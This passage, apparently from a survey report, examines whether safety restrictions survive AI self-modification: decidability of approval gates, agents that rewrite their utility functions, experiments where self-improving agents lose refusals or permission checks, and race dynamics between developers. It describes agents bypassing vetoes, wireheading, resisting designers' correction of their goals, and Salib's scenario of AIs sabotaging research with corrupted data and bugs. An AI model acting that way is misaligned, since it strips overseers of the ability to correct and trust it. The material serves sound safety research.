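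Despite their titles, the two proposals agree that no algorithm can check arbitrary programs and that some restricted programs can be checked. They differ mainly on whether an AI built under such restrictions would still count as general. Gumbau Mezquita defines generality as including unrestricted self-modification, so by that definition it would not. People who want a safe and useful AI may not need it to be general in that sense.

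### Which restrictions are decidable?

A restriction can be easy or impossible to check depending on small details of how someone states it.

| What the gate has to check | Can an algorithm always decide it? |
|---|---|
| The edit leaves the file containing the veto unchanged | Yes, by comparing the files |
| The program stops within a million steps on a given input | Yes, by running it for a million steps |
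| The program stops eventually on a given input | No |
| A robot with two possible actions and no time limit never chooses the forbidden one | No |
| The same robot never does so in its first 20 moves, with ten possible sensor readings and a cap on computation per move | Yes, by trying every sequence of readings |

A finite set of actions is not enough by itself. A robot that can only wait or press the button could wait while it runs some program T, then press the button when T finishes. A checker would again have to solve the halting problem to decide whether the robot will ever press the button.

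*The Self-Improvement Problem* sets out the conditions a gate needs to calculate a system's expected reward exactly. There must be finitely many actions and observations, a fixed number of moves, and a cap on computation for each move, and the probabilities and rewards must be exact fractions. If the gate can calculate the probabilities and rewards only to more and more decimal places, it may never be able to determine whether two scores are equal. It could then accept a change only when its approximations show a gain of at least a set minimum.

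Even a decidable check may take far too long. With ten possible readings at each of 20 moves, there are 10²⁰ sequences, and trying them all at a billion per second would take more than 3,000 years. Engineers can often shorten the work by grouping situations together, as in Steinhardt's automaton, but the check then rejects some safe programs.

The quickest check in the table, comparing two files, shows only that nobody has edited the veto. The rest of the program may have stopped sending its commands through the veto, and no algorithm can detect this for every program either.

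## Do restrictions last when the system rewrites itself?

A gate can confirm that one edit leaves a veto intact, but a self-modifying system will propose more edits. If the veto keeps the system from reaching its goal, it will see an edit that bypasses the veto as an improvement. Whether a restriction lasts therefore depends partly on how the system judges its own future versions.

### Three ways to judge a rewritten self

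*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that can rewrite itself at every step. Each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the utility function the agent will use from the next step on. In another version of the model, the agent instead chooses its policy, the rule that picks its actions. The agent adds up its utility over all future steps, but utility t steps away counts for only γᵗ as much, where γ is below 1.

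Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value.

Suppose the agent plays one game per step, wins 60% of its games and scores 1 for each win, and γ is 0.9. If it leaves itself alone, it can expect a total of

0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.9² × 0.6 + ⋯ = 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6.

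If it types the command, it finishes the current game as usual. After that, every move satisfies it equally, so assume that it never wins again. Everitt and colleagues describe three kinds of agent, which would value these options differently:

| Agent | How it judges the future | Leaving itself alone | Typing the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever utility function it will then have | 6 | 10 |
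| Ignorant | By its present utility function, assuming that it will keep playing as it does now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, predicting how its rewritten self will play | 6 | 0.6 |

The hedonistic agent types the command because it expects to score 1 forever. The ignorant agent rates the options equally, so it may type the command by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason not to, since it predicts that its successor would stop winning and it still values winning.

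Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a realistic agent starts out acting optimally, every version it turns itself into will also act optimally by the original utility function, even if the agent can make any change to itself at any time. The theorem covers only the situations the agent reaches. It also covers only changes to the agent itself, so a realistic agent might still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins.

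### Restrictions that the agent values and restrictions in its way

A realistic agent protects its utility function. It protects a restriction only if the utility function gives it a reason to.

Suppose the cake-making robot again scores 10 points for a good cake and 4 for a mediocre one, as in the example of Goertzel's design. It can make good cakes only by deleting the puppy safety module, and one attempt in a thousand would then kill the puppy. The results are the same as in that example. A realistic robot deletes the module if the penalty for killing the puppy is 1,000 points, the value of a hundred good cakes, but keeps it if the penalty is 10,000. Giving the robot some concern for the puppy is therefore not enough. The penalty has to be large enough to outweigh everything the robot loses by keeping the module, and that loss may grow as the robot improves. If a later planner could earn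 100 points per cake without the module but still only 4 with it, deleting the module would be worth 0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 10,000 = 89.9 points, even with the larger penalty.

An absolute constraint like the one Barrington proposes would avoid this trade-off, if designers could train it into the system. They could also write a utility function that directly penalizes self-modification. Everitt and colleagues point out that this would discourage useful changes too, such as faster code, and that it may be hard to allow only those.

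Preserving the original goals becomes a problem if those goals are wrong. A realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct its utility function for the same reason that it won't type the command. Everitt and colleagues add that if the designers want the utility function to change as the agent learns more, the agent may rewrite itself so that it stops learning.

Designers who don't trust an agent's goals can put the restriction in a protected core, where the agent's preferences shouldn't matter. But if the restriction obstructs a realistic agent's goals, the agent and its successors still have a reason to look for a way round it. The same is true of a tripwire that takes up the agent's time.

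### Small errors that grow

Real agents don't optimise perfectly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) kept the same model but examined what happens to the theorem when the agent's choices can fall short of the best possible value by up to a small amount ε.

Someone who looks at the agent at step t might find that it has lost much more than ε. Measured from that step onwards, the expected loss can be as large as

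min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

The second term is the most utility that the agent could ever get. The first grows exponentially, because a loss of δ at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ when the agent makes its first decision. As long as this is no more than ε, the agent may accept it. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the worst case looks like this:

| Step | Possible loss from then on | Share of everything attainable |
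|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 23 | 0.10 | 1% |
| 45 | 1.03 | 10% |
| 67 | 10 | 100% |

For example, the robot could accept an edit that has no effect until day 67, when it makes the robot stop baking forever. This is a tiny mistake by the robot's discounted standard, but a large one for people who care about day 67 as much as today and added the discounting only to make the calculations manageable. If γ were 0.99, a loss that started at 0.1% of everything attainable would take about 690 steps to reach 100%.

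Limited knowledge is less dangerous in this model. Tětek and colleagues consider agents that optimise perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or too strong a preference for the near future. These agents lose some value, but self-modification doesn't make the worst case any worse. They keep doing what is best according to their nearly correct knowledge and reject changes that it shows to be harmful.

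If the utility function is wrong by at most ε at every step, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this is 0.2 out of a possible 10, whether the agent is at step 1 or step 67. But the error has to be small in every situation. If the utility function gives full marks to a day on which the puppy dies, when it should give none, the error is 1 and the bound is 20. That is more than the 10 points available, so the bound guarantees nothing. An agent that has slightly wrong knowledge and also optimises imperfectly can again lose value exponentially.

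These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't expect every such agent to do this badly. They assume that the agent can make any change to itself, that nobody corrects it, and that it runs indefinitely. They also treat the agent as separate from its environment, so that its edits have no direct effect on the world.

The theorem assumes that the agent's choices are within ε of the best at the start, but doesn't assume this of later versions. If each later version also met this condition when it took over, then by definition the loss at that moment could not exceed ε. In this model, the danger therefore comes from relying on the first version's judgement of all its successors, and someone who could re-examine each successor would remove that danger.

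### Would an AI refuse to improve itself?

The realistic agent rejects harmful changes because it can predict them. The legal scholar Peter Salib considers an AI that can't make such predictions. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024), he argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to, because a more capable successor would threaten them just as it would threaten people.

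An AI that trains a successor with its own objective function, the formula that rewarded it in training, may still produce one with different values. Salib's reason is that an AI may not value what its objective function measures. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and there were always more chests than keys. When they later put it somewhere with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest. Similarly, an AI trained to make paperclips might come to value bending metal, while the successor it trains to make more of them learns to value casting it, in which case the first AI would have built a powerful competitor.

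Salib identifies three abilities that determine what an AI will do: seeing the risk, improving itself, and aligning its successors. He argues that they will probably emerge in that order, since nearly everyone can understand the risk, few people can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI would therefore see the risk before it could do anything about it. He predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human level, at least if the AIs can influence it.

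The claim that aligning a successor is as hard for an AI as for people is most convincing when the AI trains a new model, and weaker for smaller changes. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents rewrote the code around a frozen language model, so whatever the model had learned to value stayed the same. An AI could make many such improvements with much less risk to its goals. Salib accepts that faster hardware would also be a fairly low-risk improvement, though he thinks even that might change an AI's priorities.

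An AI also has reason to refuse to improve itself only if refusing serves its goals better than going ahead. If it expects its makers to replace it next year with a model that doesn't share its goals, even a 30% chance of a successor that does share them is an improvement by its own standard. Salib recognises that the threat of replacement matters but concludes instead that AIs might work together to hold back human research, for instance by corrupting data or adding bugs. That would slow self-improvement, but AIs that sabotaged their makers' work would hardly be under control.

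The evidence since 2024 counts against the prediction. Salib noted that GPT-4 could explain why a misaligned successor would be dangerous to an AI. Later models can presumably do the same, yet Claude now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's model research and development. Recognising the risk has evidently not been enough to make these models stop working on new ones.

Salib could reply that he exempts tool-like systems that have no model of their own goals and that people use to improve AI. Today's models may be closer to those tools than to the goal-seeking agents he has in mind. But then his argument doesn't apply to the systems now doing much of the work of improving AI, and nobody can rely on it to limit them.

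### Detected failures that keep running

Experiments can show what happens to restrictions in systems that are not perfectly rational. The most detailed is *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one that built the Darwin Gödel Machine. It follows small programs that must check for permission before they act, in tasks covering login sessions, file access, tool approval and user consent.

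Each experiment starts with a correct program, called the founder. In every generation, a language model edits a program to make it more efficient or easier to maintain, producing two new versions. Tests then determine which versions are eligible to run. A separate record shows every action a program takes, so the researchers can count the unauthorised ones. They call a program fully correct only if it also completes the permitted work, so it can't succeed by refusing everything.

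The researchers first tested programs that had passed all the original tests. After four generations, they introduced a new way for permission to lapse. Some programs had saved money by remembering earlier permission decisions, and they now acted on permissions that had lapsed. The founder program checked permission every time, so it still behaved correctly.

The researchers followed 72 lines of descent, 24 for each of three editing models. Of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 became unsafe. Those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to leave permitted work undone, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct.

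All the lines then received the new rules and new tests. What happened next depended on whether the system used the new tests or relied on recorded results. It could use either to choose which program to edit, and either to choose which program to run:

| Basis for choosing the program to edit | Basis for choosing the program to run | Unsafe at the end, out of 72 | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
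| Recorded results | Recorded results | 22 | 32 |
| New tests | Recorded results | 22 | 32 |
| Recorded results | New tests | 0 | 72 |
| New tests | New tests | 0 | 72 |

Choosing a safe program to edit did not make the system safer if an old score determined which program ran. The researchers also saw this with parts of existing self-improvement software, including the Darwin Gödel Machine's rules for its archive. In 22 of 48 histories, the system kept running the same unsafe program through 100 edits, although the archive contained a correct one. The unsafe programs had earned high scores before the rules changed, and nothing lowered those scores.

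In a matched comparison, none of the 48 histories was unsafe on the expanded tests when the scores were updated. On separate tests that combined events in new ways, 3 were unsafe with updated scores, compared with 25 without the updates. If the histories were independent, the absence of failures on the expanded tests would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

A failure can also persist when the rules stay the same. Many systems keep the current program if no new version passes the tests. This is sensible if the current program is safe, but they do it even if that program has failed the same tests. Zhang and colleagues gave two editing models the same 42 failed programs. In 14 cases across the two models, neither new version passed, so the unsafe program would have kept running. Switching back to the founder, the system's first program, restored safety in all 14.

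The success of a repair also depends on which program the editor changes. When the researchers tried to repair 42 failed programs over six generations, editing the failed programs themselves left 14 unsafe, while going back and editing the founder left only one. A failed program may contain a mistaken assumption that each new version inherits, much as Hyperagents' successors inherited the instruction to skip a security check. The advantage of editing the founder varied with the editing model, and one model repaired all its programs either way.

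These results are encouraging for restrictions that people can test for. In the main study, which ran for 12 generations, requiring each program to pass the full set of tests produced fully correct final programs. These programs cost over 43% less to run than the starting program, not counting the cost of testing. But the researchers supplied the rules, the tests and a correct starting program. The editing models never changed, and they couldn't alter the tests or how the system chose what to run. The experiments therefore show that a gate the system can't alter can preserve a restriction if people keep the gate up to date. They don't show whether a gate survives when the system can rewrite it.

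### Safety lost without an attacker

Many AI systems have no such gate for safety. They rely on what the model learned in training, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that tendency survives when agents improve themselves at ordinary tasks.

Shao and colleagues had models write their own coding problems and train on them for 200 steps, and tested the models with harmful requests every ten steps. The share of safe responses gradually fell, even though the coding problems had nothing to do with harmful requests. In another experiment, an agent that learned to use a computer by practising on its own failures stopped refusing harmful instructions and stopped avoiding fraudulent websites.

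An agent can become less safe even if its weights never change. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds solving software problems and saving useful strategies in its memory. With those strategies in memory, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The comparison doesn't show why the memory had this effect. The strategies may have encouraged the agent to finish every task, or the large amount of added text about coding may have made it less cautious.

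An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from its memories. If a customer-service agent remembers that refunds led to good ratings, it may start offering refunds to people who never asked for one. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 such cases, covering sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of the cases, several leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions that had worked well in the past but harmed the user or the business. The researchers designed the cases to be tempting, so the 60% figure isn't an estimate of how often this happens in normal use.

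Tool-building agents based on leading models created and reused tools with possible security flaws in over 76% of cases, and they failed to reject malicious tools from outside nearly 93% of the time.

A learned tendency to refuse can change whenever the model does. A shield that blocked certain actions would not have weakened as these agents learned, provided they couldn't alter it. However, many of these failures would be hard to block with a shield, because nobody can easily write a rule that distinguishes, for example, a justified refund from an unjustified one.

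Sahoo and colleagues found a similar difference when they tested their monitoring framework. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, work on 189 coding, mathematics and truthfulness tasks, with up to 20 rounds of improvement on each. The framework stopped the process if the model's output drifted too far or broke every constraint at once.

| Type of task | Improvement in quality | Broken constraints |
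|---|---|---|
| Coding | 18.3% | 0 |
| Mathematics | 16.8% | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 3.8% | 170 |

The constraints on code included valid syntax and a ban on certain imports, both of which a program can easily check. The constraints on truthfulness included a ban on fabrication, and fabrications accounted for 91 of the 170 violations. It makes sense that the easily checked constraints held better, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

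The results call for some caution because Sahoo and colleagues report in one place that 27.5% of tasks settled on a stable answer within the limit, and in another that 91.5% did. Each task also had its own rounds of improvement, so the experiment was closer to repeatedly revising an answer than to an AI rewriting itself and moving on to new work.

### When the evaluator changes too

The gates described so far used fixed tests, or tests that people updated. But a fixed test eventually becomes too easy, and some work, such as writing a scientific paper, has no simple test. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluator improve along with the agents it judges.

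Their system divides the search into periods. During each period, a single frozen evaluator scores all the agents, while possible replacements for it develop alongside them. At the end of the period, the system tests the evaluators on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as proofs that people have already graded. A new evaluator takes over only if it does better than the current one. When that happens, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from different evaluators aren't comparable.

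Even a fixed set of examples gives only an estimate of how good an evaluator is. If each estimate is within η of the true score, a replacement can be at most 2η worse than the evaluator it replaces. With η equal to one percentage point, ten replacements could lower the true score by up to 20 points. But if the original evaluator stays among the candidates every time, no later evaluator can be more than two points worse than the original.

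The method improved capability. On DeepSWE, a set of difficult programming tasks, the best agent passed 82.1%, compared with 75.0% when the evaluator was fixed. The method also evolved a more accurate grader of mathematical proofs than a search with a fixed evaluator did, with a third as much searching.

In the experiments on scientific papers, an AI reviewer from the ordinary search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as papers by people. To correct this, Iacob and colleagues collected AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted, then rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted papers by AI and by people at similar rates and was still 80% accurate. The paper-writing agents also improved, with their acceptance rate rising from 21.8% to 40.5%. But four AI reviewers made those decisions, one of them from the same search, and no person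 read the papers.

Iacob and colleagues measured performance and bias, not whether the agents obeyed safety rules. Their design could help with safety because labelled examples would stop a new evaluator from becoming more lenient about known dangers. The examples would not help with a new danger, such as the new way for permission to lapse, until somebody added examples of it. The design still relies on a protected core. The system could edit the agents, the evaluators and the part that proposed edits, but not the software that ran the scoring.

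### What claims of self-improvement rest on

Restrictions face a serious test only if the system actually gets better at improving itself. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 114 studies of self-improving systems, 90 of which called their systems recursively self-improving. Of the 173 papers in their search, 106 dated from September 2026 or later.

They found that most studies tested the final system, but few tested the process that produced it:

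| Evidence | Share of the 90 studies |
|---|---|
| Some evaluation beyond the tasks used in development | 90% |
| Evaluation on tasks that played no part in choosing changes | 60% |
| Evaluation of two or more complete reruns | 22% |

An AI assistant did most of the classification. A human reader independently classified a random sample of 30 studies, and another reader settled the disagreements. In that sample, the evidence was even weaker: 45% of studies used separate tasks and 14% evaluated reruns.

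Separate tasks matter because random noise in the scores can look like progress. Suppose a system proposes 99 useless changes and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. If the noise in each score is independent, the system will keep about four changes on average. If the noise also follows a bell curve, the system's final score will be, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations higher than its first.

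It is even harder to show that a system has become better at improving itself. A later version might make bigger gains only because it is working on something easier to improve. To rule this out, researchers have to give an early and a late version the same starting system and the same budget, then compare what they produce. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improvement process, 23 made some related comparison, but only 4 made this one.

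Chen and colleagues were examining evidence of improvement, not safety. Pu and colleagues found that studies in which systems reuse a revised improvement process look more at capability than at whether constraints survive and people can still intervene. The experiments on safety and changing evaluators have been fairly short, and most used small programs or small models:

| Experiment | What changed | How long it ran | What it measured |
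|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Small programs that check permissions | 12 generations in the main study, up to 100 edits in another | Unauthorised actions |
| Shao and colleagues, self-training | The weights of models with about 7 billion parameters | 200 training steps | Safe responses to harmful requests |
| Shao and colleagues, memory | Strategies saved by a coding agent | 3 rounds | Refusals of harmful requests |
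| Sahoo and colleagues | The output of a model with 8 billion parameters | Up to 20 rounds per task | Broken constraints |
| Iacob and colleagues | Agents and their evaluators, with fixed weights | About 21 versions per search in a robot-training task | Performance |

Christiano expects tens of improvements, and some of these runs are that long. But he had in mind gains of 30% each, while Sahoo and colleagues' model improved its code by 18% in total. None of these experiments tested whether a safety restriction survives when a system can rewrite both its own weights and the gate that approves its changes.

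## What restriction costs in capability, and who would accept the cost

A restriction can last through many rounds of self-modification if people keep its tests up to date and the system can't alter those tests. But developers also have to be willing to keep the restriction. The cake-making robot with the puppy safety module made mediocre cakes, and its makers would be tempted to remove the module if a rival's robot made better ones.

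### Three costs

Limiting an AI's actions blocks some harmless ones along with the dangerous ones. Limiting the changes it can make to itself also rules out some improvements, because any check that never approves an unsafe change must reject some safe ones. Both kinds of checking take time and computation, even when everything is approved.

As a system becomes more capable, blocking an action can mean a greater loss, because the system could have done something more valuable with it. A rejected improvement might have helped the system find further improvements, so the loss can compound. Checking could become easier or harder, since a better AI may find proofs faster but may also propose changes that are harder to check.

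In recent experiments, a guard model nearly halved Gemma 4's success rate, and Scrivens's gate for GPT-2 rejected nearly two-thirds of the safe changes. Testing each new guide for Yang and Xu's robot arm took about two hours.

A developer pays for such a check once, but a good change can save money for as long as the program runs. For example, if all the testing behind the 43% saving in the permission-checking programs had cost as much as 10,000 runs of the first program, the savings would have covered that cost after about 23,000 runs.

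A restriction can even make a system more capable. Gemma 4 did better with MENTOR's shield than with no guard, and Yang and Xu's robot did worse under a procedure without a gate.

### A gate that proves and a gate that tests

Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 changes to itself, of which 50 are improvements and 950 are bad. A gate that requires a proof for each change accepts 10 of the improvements and none of the bad changes. A gate that relies on tests accepts 45 of the improvements, but also 1% of the bad changes, or about 10.

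| | Gate that demands proof | Gate that tests |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements accepted | 10 | 45 |
| Improvements rejected | 40 | 5 |
| Bad changes accepted | 0 | 9 or 10 |
| Share of accepted changes that are bad | 0% | About 17% |

The gate that requires proof loses 80% of the improvements, while the gate that uses tests loses only 10%. The testing gate rejects 99% of bad changes, but bad proposals are so much more common than good ones that about one in six of the changes it accepts is bad.

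Which gate is better depends on how much harm a bad change does. If each improvement is worth 1 point and each bad change costs d points, the gate that demands proof gains 10 points and the gate that tests gains about

45 − 9.5d.

Testing is therefore the better choice as long as a bad change does less than about 3.7 times as much harm as an improvement does good. That is probably true if most bad changes only make the system slower and engineers can reverse them.

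But if one bad change in a hundred would be catastrophic, and the tests catch those no better than other bad changes, the testing gate has about a 9% chance of accepting at least one catastrophic change in the first 1,000 proposals. Over 10,000 proposals, the chance rises to about 61%.

The difference in capability also grows quickly. If each improvement makes the system 1% more capable, and the bad changes don't slow it down, the system with the proof gate is 2.7 times as capable after ten batches. The system with the testing gate is 88 times as capable, if it has avoided catastrophe. A developer in a close race may find it very hard to give up that extra capability.

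Developers could use both gates. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 changes affect parts of the system where a mistake could be catastrophic, and the improvements are spread evenly. If the developers demand proof for those 100 and rely on tests for the other 900, they will accept about 41 or 42 improvements and no catastrophic changes. That is only three or four fewer improvements than they would get by testing everything. But they have to know which changes could be catastrophic, and even a small change, such as a memory note, can affect everything a system does later.

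The order of the checks also affects how long they take. If a test takes a minute and an attempted proof takes an hour, trying to prove all 1,000 changes takes 1,000 hours. Testing them first and attempting proofs only for those that pass takes about 71 hours, but loses about one of the ten provable improvements.

### When a restriction protects an ability

Some restrictions preserve an ability that a system would otherwise lose. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines when an agent that modifies itself can still learn reliably from examples. It describes a "utility-learning tension", in which a change that looks good by the agent's own measure may undermine its ability to learn.

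For example, suppose people teach the robot which arm positions are acceptable by correcting it on ten positions. The robot describes each position by a number x between −1 and 1, and calls a position acceptable if some polynomial in x is positive there. A polynomial of degree 1 changes sign at most once, so it allows at most one boundary between acceptable and unacceptable positions. A polynomial of degree 9 allows up to nine, which is enough to match any pattern of answers for ten positions. If the robot uses degree 9, fitting all ten corrections is very little evidence of how it will judge an eleventh position, since it could have fitted the ten opposite corrections just as well.

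The capacity of a family of rules, also called its VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, is the size of the largest set of cases for which the family can match every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. Here, the family of rules of degree d or less has capacity d + 1.

If the robot can raise the degree by one whenever this increases its utility, its best fit to the corrections never gets worse, because the higher-degree family includes all the old rules. If higher degrees keep increasing its utility and nobody sets a limit, its capacity grows forever.

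Write G for all the rules that the agent could reach, given how it chooses its changes. Wang and colleagues prove that some number of examples is enough for reliable learning, whatever distribution the examples come from, if and only if there is a finite K such that

VC(G) ≤ K.

Learning is reliable here if the agent's error is very likely to be close to the lowest error that any rule in G could achieve. With m examples, the difference is at most roughly √(K/m), ignoring constants and smaller terms. With 10,000 corrections and a capacity K of 100, this bound is about 0.1. If K is 10,000, the bound is about 1, which guarantees nothing because no error rate can be higher than 1.

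The limit has to cover all the versions the agent can reach, taken together. A version that can follow only one fixed rule has zero capacity, but if the agent can become a different version for every possible rule, the versions together can match any pattern of answers.

The theorem assumes that the examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. It also covers only one kind of self-modification at a time and leaves out computing time. Real agents often violate all of these assumptions, for instance by choosing which data to collect or by changing their tools and memory together. Wang and colleagues say that the idea may still be useful in such cases, but that the proofs would need other methods.

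Another reason for caution is that real computers have limited memory. A program stored in N bits can take at most 2ᴺ forms, so its capacity is at most N and never becomes infinite in practice. It may still be far too large for the available data. By this bound, a model with a billion 16-bit weights could have a capacity of up to 16 billion, and nobody will give it that many corrections. But the paper acknowledges that large models often learn well from much less data than the worst case requires. An agent that exceeds the limit loses a guarantee, but it may still be able to learn.

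Wang and colleagues propose a gate with two conditions. The new version must stay within a family of limited capacity that people chose in advance, and it must do clearly better than the old version on separate validation examples. Suppose that, for every rule in the family, the error measured on these examples is within ε of the true error. The gate accepts a change only if the measured error falls by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is the smallest real improvement that people want. Then

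true new error ≤ measured new error + ε
≤ measured old error − ε − τ
≤ true old error − τ.

Every accepted change therefore reduces the true error by at least τ. The assumption about ε might be false, but that risk applies once to the whole family and doesn't grow with the number of changes. Yudkowsky wanted proof to keep the risk from accumulating, and here a limit on capacity does so without any proof about goals. The guarantee covers only prediction errors, though, and it holds only if the agent can't weaken the gate.

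The gate rejects many real improvements. If ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1, the measured error has to fall by 5 points, and the gate might reject a change that truly reduces the error by as much as 8. The gate also limits the number of changes. If the robot starts with an error rate of 30% and no rule in the family can get below 10%, the gate can accept at most 20 changes.

### Keeping a system teachable

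*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), a follow-up paper, applies this to people's ability to correct an AI. It calls a self-modifying agent "teachable" if it can still learn new corrections, rules and goals after any change it is allowed to make to itself. An agent with too much capacity relative to the number of corrections could treat each one as a special case and otherwise behave as before.

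An agent could also become unteachable by losing capacity. For instance, it might discard whatever it uses to represent consent because this doesn't help with its main task, and people could then no longer teach it anything that depends on consent. The 2025 paper proves a related result, that limiting a system to a fixed amount of memory can make a learnable problem unlearnable. Restricting an AI by limiting its capacity could therefore make it harder to correct.

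Wang and colleagues recommend rejecting changes that make an agent too hard to correct, and reserving part of the agent for learning from corrections. They accept that this may reduce performance, and compare it to keeping a safe braking distance, which slows a driver down a little but leaves room to stop.

In a small experiment with artificial data, they stopped one model's training at a fixed limit and let another continue well past it. Stopping early cost almost nothing in accuracy:

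| | Training with a limit | Training without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar data | 91.7% | 91.5% |
| Accuracy on shifted data | 36.9% | 37.0% |
| Gap between test loss and training loss | 0.030 | 0.058 |
| Improvement after the same correction | 0.0050 | 0.0044 |

The model with the limit also gained slightly more from the correction, but the difference was much smaller than the variation in the results, which was more than 0.003 for each model. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the limit kept the model easier to correct. We can also infer little from it about how much capability a large AI system that rewrites its own code would lose under such a limit.

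Filters and shields can work even if the AI isn't teachable. If people discover a new danger and can describe it precisely, they can add it to the shield's list. Teachability matters most for questions that nobody can turn into a rule, such as whether a customer deserves a refund.

### Will careful projects finish last?

In 2013 Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala argued that a team willing to use imperfect methods would build a general AI before a team that insisted on proof. They were writing about the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), which they thought planned to develop a perfect theory and then use it to build an AI before anyone else did. They expected the first general AIs to be big, messy systems, and wanted researchers to develop safety measures for those as well.

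They compared two strategies. One had a 10% chance of achieving complete safety. The other had a 40% chance of producing a measure that was itself only 40% likely to work. The second strategy gives

0.4 × 0.4 = 16%,

so they preferred it. They also pointed out that people would make compromises and mistakes when they built the "provably safe" AI, so it would need ordinary safety measures too.

Yudkowsky answered that he had seen many safety ideas whose inventors might have given them a 40% chance of working, when he knew the real chance was 0%. If he was right, the second strategy is worthless. With Fox and Sotala's other figures unchanged, the second strategy is better only if the measure has more than a 25% chance of working.

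Fox and Sotala had partly anticipated this. They thought that when people intuitively judge something 99% certain to fail, the real figure is more like 70%. A measure that works 30% of the time would give the second strategy a 12% chance of success, still slightly better than 10%. But this is a general point about overconfidence, and it doesn't answer a specific argument that a particular measure will fail.

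They also accepted that pursuing proof could be right, even with a low chance of success, if the first general AI were certain to improve itself explosively soon after it was built. They weren't certain of that, and wanted people to work on both approaches. Another participant replied that a theory would still be needed even if progress were slow, because poorly understood AIs couldn't help solve a problem that nobody could state accurately, and would eventually be in control.

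Fox and Sotala were right that developers who didn't prove alignment would finish before those who tried to. Companies improved large language models without proving anything about the models' goals, while researchers working on tiling still describe their results as sketches. This makes safety measures for imperfect systems necessary, but it doesn't show that the available ones are good enough.

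### Conitzer's game

Even if every developer would prefer a slower and safer approach, each might worry that the others won't slow down. Conitzer uses a simple game to study this. Two parties, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A party that starts gains a benefit of 1. Each process that either of them starts also causes an expected damage of r to both. If the damage adds up, the payoffs for the first party are:

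| | Other party starts | Other party doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First party starts | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| First party doesn't | −r | 0 |

Starting changes a party's payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other party does. If r is less than 1, each party does better by starting. But if r is more than 1/2 and both start, each ends up with less than the 0 it would have had if neither had. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma when r is between 1/2 and 1. For example, with r = 3/4, both parties start and each loses 1/2.

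With r = 1/4, both parties start and each gains 1/2, so neither has reason to regret starting. With r = 3/2, neither should start, even if it cares only about itself.

Conitzer also considers a case where a second process adds no danger to the first. This would be so if such processes either always destroy humanity or never do, and nobody knows which. Both parties then get 1 − r if both start. If r is less than 1, both start and both benefit. If r is more than 1, each party should hold back if the other does, but should start if the other starts, because the danger is there anyway. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. The parties need to trust each other, but neither gains by breaking an agreement that the other keeps.

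Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If one of them lights candles and the house is flammable, everything burns, so the other might as well enjoy candles too. Conitzer thinks they could get into this absurd situation through habit, if they had always lit tiny candles safely and one day could only buy very large ones. AI developers are similarly used to everyone pressing ahead.

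Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between these two models. If a second process adds half as much damage as the first, then by the same reasoning the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when r is between 2/3 and 1, and a Stag Hunt when r is between 1 and 2. When r is above 2, neither party should start.

The parties may also disagree about r. If one party thinks r is 1/4, it will start regardless. If the other thinks r is 3/2 and that the damage isn't additive, it will then start too, although it would much prefer that neither had.

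Restrictions can create the same problem even when both parties are right to start. Take r = 1/4 with damage that adds up, and suppose a party can halve the damage from its own process by accepting restrictions that cost it 0.2 of its benefit. If both parties start, the first party's payoffs are:

| | Other party restricts | Other party doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First party restricts | 0.55 | 0.425 |
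| First party doesn't | 0.625 | 0.5 |

Each party does better without restrictions, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both accepted them. A party that restricts itself bears the whole loss in capability and gets only half of the benefit. With more parties, each would get an even smaller share. If the loss were less than 0.125, however, each party would gain by accepting restrictions even if the other did not. Shields and gates that reduce capability less could therefore make an agreement less necessary.

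### Reasons to build it anyway

The AI researcher Jeff Clune helped create the Darwin Gödel Machine and co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that works on self-improving AI. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he takes the risks very seriously but gives three reasons for going ahead.

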